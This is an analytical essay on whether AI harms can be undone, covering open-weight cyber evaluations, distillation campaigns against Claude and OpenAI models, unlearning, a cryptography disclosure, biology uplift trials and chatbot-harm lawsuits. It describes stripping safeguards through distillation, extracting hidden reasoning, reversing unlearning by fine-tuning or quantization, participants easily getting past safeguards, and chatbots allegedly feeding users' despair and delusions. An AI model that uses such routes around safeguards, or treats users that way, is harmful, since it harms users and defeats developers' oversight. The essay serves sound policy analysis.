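Image models don't need to be near the frontier to cause some of the clearest harm. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children. Older models keep working even after developers release safer ones.

The evidence on hacking is more mixed. In July 2026, in the days before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. In one, the model had to turn each of 41 known flaws in software that powers the Chrome browser into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*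 (Shen, 2026). The US models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation from other models may help explain the gap.

The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models and 11 for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model the institutes had tested before. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no staff defending it, so the result applies mainly to small, poorly protected organizations.

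The gap between 32.2% and 76.2% makes the situation look somewhat safer than it was. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public can use those models only with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The difference between what the US models and Kimi K3 would do for an ordinary criminal was therefore smaller than 44 percentage points, although nobody has measured it.

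Open models are also catching up. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that the best ones matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute regards this lag as time for defenders to prepare, but does not treat it as a forecast, because open models may take longer to match the unusually large gains that two closed models made in April 2026. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found Kimi K3 substantially more reliable on long hacking tasks than earlier open models.

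A model's price may matter as much as its ability. UK AISI estimated that a long attack on its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could run it against about 70 different targets for the price of one attempt with Opus.

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which offer unauthorized access to hosted models. The NCSC did not estimate how many attackers used open models and how many used resellers, so its report doesn't show how much of the rise open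 weights caused. The difference matters because a closed developer that discovers a reseller can shut its accounts, but nobody can cut off access to a model that attackers have already downloaded.

The agency also stressed that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The current attack software is also easy to detect, though later versions may be stealthier. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that defences can cope with the spread of AI, at least for now. But old techniques can still do permanent damage. If a criminal uses one to copy a clinic's patient records, the clinic can fix the weakness the same day but can't retrieve the copies.

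So far, published weights have contributed to serious and partly permanent harm, but there is no good evidence that they have caused a catastrophe. This is somewhat reassuring about the models of 2026, but much less so about future ones, because the best closed models could already do things that Kimi K3 could not when Moonshot published it.

### Personal data in the weights

A model's hacking ability becomes less important as defenders fix the flaws it can exploit and better models appear. But large models sometimes retain details of individual training records, such as a patient's medical history, and this private information can become more dangerous with age because people may find better ways to extract it.

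Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, examine this problem under European privacy law. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published draft guidelines on when data counts as anonymous. Under the draft, the chance of being identified must be insignificant for every person in the data, including the most unusual ones. If better techniques later make identification likely, the data counts as personal again.

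Developers usually check for such leaks by attacking their own model. In a common test, the attacker looks at how the model responds to a person's record and guesses whether the record was in the training data. When the attack fails, the model may be safe or the attack may be too weak. Brännvall and colleagues describe a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand. If a developer runs this test on 1,000 training records, the developer should expect one flag by chance even if the model leaks nothing. A few more flags would not stand out, so the developer could miss several people whose data had leaked.

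When a stronger attack appears, a closed model's developer can repeat the test and then patch or withdraw the model. A developer that has published the weights can also repeat the test, but can only learn how serious the problem is. Brännvall and colleagues therefore suggest testing with a safety margin before release, by assuming an attacker who knows more than the developer expects. They concede that the margin may not cover kinds of attack not yet invented.

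Differential privacy offers stronger protection. It usually works by adding random noise during training, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the finished model. The limit holds against any attack invented later, so it suits a release that nobody can reverse. But the noise makes the model less accurate. A strict limit often makes a large model's predictions too inaccurate to be useful, so developers choose a looser one that protects people less.

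Removing a person's data afterwards is harder. If a patient withdraws consent, the developer can retrain at least part of the model without the patient's record, which is expensive for a large model. Cheaper methods try to erase the record's influence without retraining, but developers have trouble confirming that these methods worked, and removing some people's records can leave other people's more exposed. Either way, the developer can correct only its own copy. The patient would have to find everyone who downloaded the old weights and ask each of them to do the same.

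## Does cutting off access stop copying through distillation?

A developer can lose control of a model's abilities even if the weights never leave its servers. A rival can ask the model many questions and train another model on the answers, a process called distillation. The first model is called the teacher and the second the student. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distill someone else's model without permission. The owner can close those companies' accounts, but by then they may already have collected the answers they need.

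### How a student learns from a teacher

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, set out the standard version of the method. A model that labels pictures gives each possible label a score, *z*, and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Suppose the teacher scores a picture of a dog 6 for "dog", 4 for "wolf" and 0 for "car". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 88%, 12% and 0.2%. At a temperature of 2, "wolf" rises to 26% and "car" to 3.5%. The student can now learn that the picture looks much more like a wolf than a car, which it couldn't learn from the label "dog" alone.

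Training then adjusts the student's weights to reduce this loss, which measures how far the student is from its targets:

L = α · T² · H(p, q) + (1 − α) · H(y, q′)

Here p and q are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at the same high temperature, y is the correct label, and q′ is the student's probabilities at a temperature of 1. H is the cross-entropy, −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, which for a given p is smallest when q equals p. The weight α determines how much the student follows the teacher rather than the label. The factor T² keeps a high temperature from weakening the teacher's influence on the training.

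Outsiders usually see only a chatbot's text, not its full word probabilities, so they train the student to make each word of the teacher's answers more likely. With enough answers, this has much the same effect as training on the probabilities, because a word the teacher picks 88% of the time will appear in about 880 of 1,000 answers to the same question. This is one reason distillers send so many requests. They can also have the teacher grade the student's own answers and use the grades as rewards in further training.

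According to *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020), a student the same size as its teacher can perform as well or better.

The most valuable text is often the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, which helps little with the next problem, while the reasoning includes the choice of method, the false starts and the checks. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore try to hide their models' exact reasoning from users. In *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, 许 reports an experiment by Anthropic in which a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. A student trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%, so the first student failed about 30% fewer tasks. OpenAI also found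 exact reasoning more useful than summaries when it trained students on coding and defensive security work, according to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. Both companies have a commercial interest in hiding their models' reasoning, but their results agree.

### Why the safeguards may not carry over

A closed model's account checks, filters and monitoring are separate from the model, so distillation doesn't copy them. The model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is in its weights, but a student model learns to refuse only if its training data includes refusals. Someone who collects a million answers about programming will get few refusals and can delete them.

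Someone may be able to copy a dangerous ability through distillation without ever asking the original model a forbidden question, because harmless answers can pass on the ability too. For example, a student model that learns to find software flaws so that programmers can fix them also learns a skill that hackers can use.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from an industry body, warns that copying a model's abilities without its safety measures makes misuse more likely. Anthropic claimed more strongly in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that illicit copies are "unlikely to retain" the original's safeguards, but it gave no test results. It added in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that companies had released distilled models without comparably strong protections, and it accused Zhipu, now Z.AI, of distilling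 the hacking abilities of leading US models.

A company that distills a model can still take its own precautions, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. Kimi K3 attempted attacks in government tests, which suggests that Moonshot did not. A company that doesn't take precautions is at least as much to blame as distillation itself.

### The campaigns of 2026

In February, Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. All three mainly tried to copy Claude's strongest skills, such as coding, using software tools and working through long tasks. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and write out the reasoning behind finished answers.

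Anthropic noticed MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. None of the three accused companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations.

In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused China in a memo of distilling American models on an industrial scale, the security association ASIS reported. In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.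 According to the agencies, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

Later that month OpenAI described a campaign against its own models in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The activity began in early July and grew until 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. By 28 July, when the company says it fully stopped the operation, there were 15,000 suspicious users. OpenAI blamed a "core cluster" of the activity on people working for Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI published no technical evidence for this and wasn't sure that all the activity was connected. If OpenAI is right about Moonshot, the data probably came too late to contribute much to Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published that same month, but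 it could have helped with later models.

China's commerce ministry called the agencies' accusations groundless. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, accused the US of a double standard and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in a Chinese state newspaper). The foreign ministry dismissed the claims as smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry is right that distillation is common, but calling the technique neutral doesn't answer Anthropic's complaint about fake accounts and broken terms of service.

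Parts of the US agencies' account are hard to accept as written. They list 12 models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) dates to August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025. V3 first appeared in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, so the original versions could not have learned from either model. DeepSeek later released updated versions of V3 and R1, and the agencies may have meant those, but Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period they give. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources. OpenAI released that model's weights openly, so Moonshot didn't need a fraudulent account to use it, and no change to OpenAI's accounts could have prevented it.

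These errors don't rule out copying by DeepSeek. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. But the list is poor evidence of which models learned from which others, or what they learned.

### How much ability comes from copying

The US agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' AI development. Anthropic makes the milder claim that the companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says distillation is one of the things that help Chinese developers follow American ones more closely.

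Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits of distillation as "very jagged". A company without its own training methods for a particular skill can quickly gain a lot from a model that is good at it, but most distillation is fairly benign work, such as using a model to clean up existing data.

Even at 10,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would total 1.5 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. They could still have had a large effect, because a small amount of excellent material late in training can matter far more than its share suggests, especially for a skill that is rare in ordinary text.

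Test scores offer a rough check. In *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the coding company Cognition compares Kimi K3 with several rivals, including Claude Fable 5.1, a later version of the model that Moonshot allegedly distilled. Cognition made SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further.

| Coding test | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2% | 50.0% | 50.9% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 67.4% |
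| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 91.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 55.8% |

Kimi K3 is slightly ahead of Claude on one test and far behind on another, so if Moonshot did copy Claude, it didn't copy everything equally well. Cognition's further training added about 5 points on each test, so a student's abilities also depend on its developer's own work. The Frontier Model Forum says they depend partly on how many answers the developer can collect and partly on how much computing power the developer has.

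None of this shows how good Kimi K3 would have been without Claude. Finding out would require training the same student model twice, once with the teacher's answers and once without them. Anthropic's experiment with full and summarized reasoning is closer to this than anything the US agencies published, but it measures only how much full reasoning adds over summaries. Distillation probably saves its users time and money on particular skills, but it probably doesn't explain everything they have achieved.

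### What the new defences achieve

In October, Anthropic said early evidence showed that distillers were harvesting about 90 to 99% less data. 许 explains that the figure refers to Claude's reasoning. Anthropic restricted access to that reasoning, trained classifiers to block attempts to extract it, and tightened limits on accounts that keep trying. It also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

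If the amount distillers can collect each month falls by 90%, a campaign that used to take one month would take ten. After a 99% drop, it would take more than eight years, and by then the teacher model would be out of date. Slowing distillers down therefore helps a good deal, even if Anthropic never stops them completely.

The estimate probably misses some copying, because Anthropic can count only the distillers it recognizes. Anthropic also warns that distillers can move to models with weaker protection, so it wants other developers and hosts to adopt similar defences. Many have little incentive to do so, because distillers are paying customers. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning them away.

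OpenAI reported its own progress in November, in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. According to O'Shei, attempts to extract hidden reasoning in the company's internal tests succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, about 8,600 of the 16,000 prompts from late July would succeed against the older model and 32 against the newer one. Real distillers may try methods that OpenAI's testers didn't. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, after breaking up the July campaign, so shutting down one group of accounts had not made the next model hard to exploit.

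The defences also affect honest customers. Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but that could be hundreds in every million. O’Shei objects to hiding a model's reasoning because users pay for it and need it to notice when an AI agent is going wrong. If they can't see it, a faulty agent may run longer and do more damage. A summary may catch an obvious mistake, but perhaps not a subtle one.

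The US agencies recommend a riskier defence, in which companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful for training. A student model's developer might not notice the change, but an innocent customer might miss it too. If the pharmacy chain in the earlier example sent thousands of similar questions about dosages, a company might mistake it for a distiller and deliberately give it worse answers, whereas blocking its account would at least alert the chain to a problem.

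### What remains after the accounts are closed

All these measures apply only to future requests. The answers a distiller has already saved are ordinary text files, which it can copy and use to train any number of student models. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign unusually early, but neither cutting off MiniMax nor retiring the teacher model would have removed the answers MiniMax had already collected.

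Deleting the saved answers wouldn't help much either once a student model has learned from them. Its developer can use the student to produce training data for the next model or to help with research. Wildeford argues in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that distillation therefore improves not only a company's current model but also its starting point for later ones. After a few generations, it would be very hard to tell which abilities came from the original teacher.

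If the student is a closed model, the teacher's developer can ask the student's developer to shut it down, sue, or press a government to act. These steps mostly stop working once the student's weights are public. Cognition, an American company, needed only Kimi K3's published weights to build SWE-2. If the US agencies are right about where Kimi K3's training data came from, SWE-2 now contains some of what Kimi K3 learned from Claude, and Moonshot can't remove it.

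Governments may have more control over computing power than over data. Anthropic argues that restricting exports of advanced chips limits both large-scale distillation and a rival's own training. Having fewer chips would make saved answers less useful to a company that hasn't trained on them yet, but it would not undo finished training.

It is also unclear whether distillation breaks the law. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, doubts that copyright gives the teacher model's developer much protection. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* a US court confirmed that copyright requires a human author, so a chatbot's answers may not be protected at all. Copyright also doesn't cover ideas or methods of operation, and Karim argues that distillation copies a model's behaviour rather than its text. He compares the student model to someone who takes careful notes at a professor's public lectures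 and then builds a course from them.

The comparison fits a distiller who pays for an ordinary account in a country the company serves. It fits less well when the distiller uses a false identity to get around the company's restrictions, which is more like sneaking into lectures from which the professor has excluded you. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that distillers broke their terms of service, and a claim for breach of contract may be stronger than one for copyright infringement. But a contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it, and someone who downloads a student model's weights has usually made no agreement with the teacher model's developer.

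Damages from a successful lawsuit could still largely compensate for the commercial harm by making up for lost sales. A court could also order a company to delete a student model, if the company is within the court's jurisdiction and the model's weights are not yet public.

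## Can hazardous information be made harmless after disclosure?

If a chatbot explains to someone how to do something dangerous, the developer can retrain or retire the model the next day, and a court may be able to order the company to delete it, but that person will still know what they read.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines such hazards as risks that arise when people spread true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. In the earlier example, the pharmacy chatbot's wrong dose is dangerous only while people believe it, so a correction that reaches them in time makes it harmless. That remedy doesn't work for accurate instructions, because they contain no error to correct.

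Bostrom also distinguishes several forms of the hazard. Specific data, such as a weapon's blueprint, may be dangerous, and so may a general idea without details. Even drawing attention to something already known can increase the risk, because it suggests to others where to look.

Information is useful to an attacker only while the method or access it describes still works. A stolen door code is useless once the owner changes the code. Defenders can therefore sometimes make information harmless without taking it back from anyone. This often works well for software, because a disclosed flaw becomes less dangerous as people update their systems. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen, however, stays dangerous until biological defences improve, which may take years.

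### Removing knowledge from a model

Developers can use machine unlearning to try to stop a model from repeating hazardous information. This technique alters a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a widely used method. It works on the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. The developer adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

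L = ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

Here h(x_f) is the altered model's activations on hazardous text, u is a fixed random direction and c scales u. The first term pushes those activations towards noise. The second term keeps the activations on ordinary text, h(x_r), close to those of the original model, h₀(x_r), and α sets the weight of this term. On one model with 7 billion parameters, the method cut the score on hazardous biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would score 25%. The score on general knowledge fell by only about one percentage point.

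A low score after unlearning doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained unlearned models on some of the facts that unlearning was meant to remove, then tested them on other such facts that could not be inferred from the first set. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the second set. Retraining could not have restored those facts if unlearning had erased them, so the methods had mostly hidden the knowledge.

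Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) reported in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods. Models trained without the hazardous material have resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps.

Knowledge can also return by accident. People often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it fits on a smaller computer. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this on models trained to forget certain books and news articles. With unlearning methods that protect a model's other abilities, the models retained on average 21% of the material they were meant to forget, and 83% after rounding to four bits per weight. These methods change each weight only slightly, so many weights can round to the same values they would have without unlearning.

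Distillation may offer a more durable method. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues first suppressed an ability in one model and then trained a partly randomized copy on its outputs. The copy learned the abilities the first model still displayed but little of the suppressed one. In small-scale tests on language and arithmetic, the copy resisted retraining as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and took 60 to 80% as much compute to produce.

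These weaknesses matter most for open-weight models. Users of a closed model can't round its weights, and they can retrain it only if the developer sells that service, so knowledge that unlearning hid but didn't remove may stay hidden.

Even perfect unlearning affects only future answers. Suppose 40 people obtain dangerous instructions from a closed model before its developer notices. Unlearning stops the model from giving the instructions to anyone else, but the first 40 people still have them. The developer may still have their account records and can pass these to the police, who can question people and seize equipment. That may prevent an attack, but it depends on finding every reader and everyone they shared the instructions with.

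### Software flaws and the machines nobody updates

Software companies have long dealt with disclosed hazards. When a company fixes a flaw, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find out what was wrong. They can then exploit the flaw for as long as people keep running the old version.

AI is helping people find and fix software flaws faster. According to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. The British government also tried AI systems on its own networks, in a project planned as a four-week pilot, and found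 hundreds of potential security problems.

At that point, officials had not seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported AI-assisted attacks, but they used familiar weaknesses, not the newly discovered ones.

Defenders may soon have less time. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had just solved UK AISI's hardest hacking exercise, which contained no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC advised organizations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours.

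Many organizations are much slower than that. According to the agency's annual report, even hackers linked to foreign states often get in through flaws that already have a patch. Horne also criticized organizations for saving money by continuing to use systems that their makers no longer support.

An example shows why these old systems matter so much. Suppose 10,000 servers share a flaw, and 100 of them are too old to update. Each day, the owners of half the updatable servers that are still unpatched install the patch.

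| Days after the patch | Updatable servers still exposed | Old servers still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 100 |
| 7 | 77 | 100 |
| 14 | about 1 | 100 |

After a week, most of the servers still exposed are ones that will never be patched. Faster patching reduces the danger during the first week but does not protect those 100 machines. Their owners have to replace them, disconnect them or put other protection in front of them.

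The NCSC still expects defenders to keep a structural advantage because they own the systems and can monitor and change them. This is a good reason for optimism about software, provided that defenders act.

### The December 2026 cryptography disclosure

In the most important recent case, AI developers found hazardous information and chose not to publish it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they existed long before the models did. The companies reported them to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They are also strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks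 on widely used cryptography.

Anthropic had handled an earlier set of discoveries differently. In July it published improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most common cipher of its type. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected systems in use. Publishing them could help researchers without exposing anyone's data. The findings announced in December, by contrast, concern algorithms that people rely on now.

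Keeping a method secret only delays its spread. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, so a third developer could plausibly do the same, and Anthropic and OpenAI themselves point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. The delay gives people time to switch to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods that are designed to withstand quantum computers and rest on different mathematics that doesn't share the weaknesses.

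But to persuade people to switch, the authorities had to reveal that something was wrong, which is itself a hint of the kind Bostrom describes. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to accelerate the move. It didn't name the broken algorithms, but it listed ones that operators should look for in their systems. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, published within hours, Valsorda (2026) inferred from the list that a popular family of methods, 256-bit elliptic curves, was probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) was less sure, because the agency's recommended alternatives had already appeared in its older guidance. Either way, outsiders were narrowing down the secret on the first day. The authorities could hardly have avoided this, since operators can't replace an algorithm without knowing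 which ones to look for.

Post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, according to Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). People whose devices update automatically will get this protection without doing anything. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to it in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. An executive order had already brought the deadline for US federal agencies forward from 2035 to 2030 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

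As with ordinary software flaws, some equipment will not be upgraded. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the NSA warned that the cryptography in certain products is fixed for their whole working life, so buying one today could create a lasting weakness. In *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, Segal (2026) expects small firms that keep critical data on their own networks to struggle more than those that rely on large cloud providers.

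Encrypted data that someone else has already copied is a harder problem, because switching to new encryption later doesn't protect the copy. An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and keep it until they can decrypt it. The NSA says adversaries are already doing this, in a press release quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). A hospital that adopts the new standards in 2027 protects what it sends from then on, but if an eavesdropper copied its records in 2025 and learns to decrypt them in 2035, the hospital can do nothing about that copy.

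The distinction also explains why signatures are easier to repair than secrets. Websites and software companies use digital signatures to prove who they are. Once every device rejects the weak signature methods, an attacker gains little by forging such signatures, even after collecting old ones for years. Valsorda cautions that this works only if no vulnerable method remains trusted, so a single forgotten one can leave a system open to attack.

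Copied data matters more the longer it has to stay secret. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) points out that the NSA has secrets it wants to protect for 75 years or more, while hardly anyone will care about its author's Amazon purchases by then. People can make some stolen information useless, for instance by changing a password, but they can't change a genetic disease or the fact that they once acted as an informant.

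The immediate danger appears to be small. US agencies denied an "immediate and widespread threat", and Whitehouse didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. If that holds, the case will be a fairly successful example of testing before release, because the developers found the hazard while they could still choose whom to tell, a choice they would have lost by publishing the models' weights first. But the warning came too late to protect any data that eavesdroppers had already recorded, and even the fastest action by the companies would not have protected all of it.

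### How much models help beginners with biology

Biology has no equivalent of quickly switching to a new standard, so the harm from a disclosure depends largely on how much it helps an attacker. Researchers have measured this by giving some beginners an AI model and others only the internet. The results differ sharply between written tasks and laboratory work.

Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) describes a small trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans by people with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and plans by people using Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The margins of error were wide, at 13 percentage points either way for each group, but the gap worried Anthropic and was part of the evidence behind its decision to release the model with stronger safeguards.

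*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers a wider range of problems solvable at a computer. Beginners worked on eight sets of tasks related to biological security, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had attempted four of the sets, and the beginners with AI beat them on three. The models alone often did better than the beginners using them, which suggests that the beginners weren't getting all the help the models could give. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting past the models' safeguards to obtain sensitive information.

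The largest laboratory study found much less benefit from AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial in the summer of 2025, in which 153 beginners attempted practical tasks meant to represent the skills needed to work with viruses. Only 5.2% of the group with AI (about four people) completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the group with only the internet (about five). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but even that difference could have been due to chance.

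The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Even a modest gain could matter in a process with many steps. If five independent steps each became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole process would become more than five times as likely to succeed. The trial showed no sign of such an effect, but only about nine people finished, so it could hardly have detected one.

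### Public information and practical skill

Sceptics conclude from results like these that a model adds little by repeating information that was already public. They also conclude that the real barrier is manual skill, which nobody acquires by reading.

The studies provide fairly direct evidence against the argument that models add little to public information, because the comparison groups also had the internet and still did worse on tasks done at a computer. A model can select the relevant facts from thousands of papers, explain them to a beginner and point out a mistake in a plan. Some practical knowledge is also hard to find in print. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), by Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, contains 322 questions about solving problems in the laboratory. Expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3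 scored 43.8%.

The argument about practical skill is stronger. About 95% of the beginners in the laboratory trial failed to finish the core tasks, whichever tools they had. This is good evidence that AI models of mid-2025 did not turn ordinary people into competent virologists within a few weeks. It is much weaker evidence about a trained biologist who lacks one piece of specialist knowledge, or a group with money and several years to practise. Models have also improved considerably since the trial.

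The trial measured how much a model helps someone now, but an irreversible disclosure also has to be safe later. Instructions that a beginner can't follow in 2026 may become usable once the same person has taken a laboratory course or can ask a better model what went wrong. A software flaw disclosed in 2026 will probably be useless to attackers by 2036, except against the oldest machines, but accurate biological instructions will still work just as well unless somebody has built defences against them.

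A leak today may make little lasting difference if, by 2036, better models that can supply the same instructions are widely available without safeguards. But the leak would still bring the danger forward, and the lost years matter if governments would have used them to extend DNA screening, develop vaccines faster and detect outbreaks sooner.

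## What can later fixes do for people already harmed by chatbots?

A chatbot can also injure its user without revealing dangerous information. In lawsuits filed since 2024, families allege that chatbots encouraged despair, fed delusions or gave bad medical advice, often over weeks or months of conversation. The companies have since changed their products, in some cases substantially. These changes can protect other users, but they help someone already affected only if the harm is continuing or the person can still recover.

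### Three deaths and what changed afterwards

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had talked at length with invented personas on Character.AI, a companion chatbot app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October, alleging that the intimate conversations led to his death. According to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), Character.AI replied that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output, that product liability law did not cover a service, and that the complaint identified no legal duty. A federal judge let most of the claims proceed in May 2025. The parties then settled, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused the death. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, dates the settlement to 2025. Court filings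 disclosed the settlement in January 2026 but not its terms.

Around the time of the lawsuit, Character.AI introduced a pop-up that directs users who mention self-harm to the US 988 suicide lifeline. It announced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024, and in November 2025 it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters.

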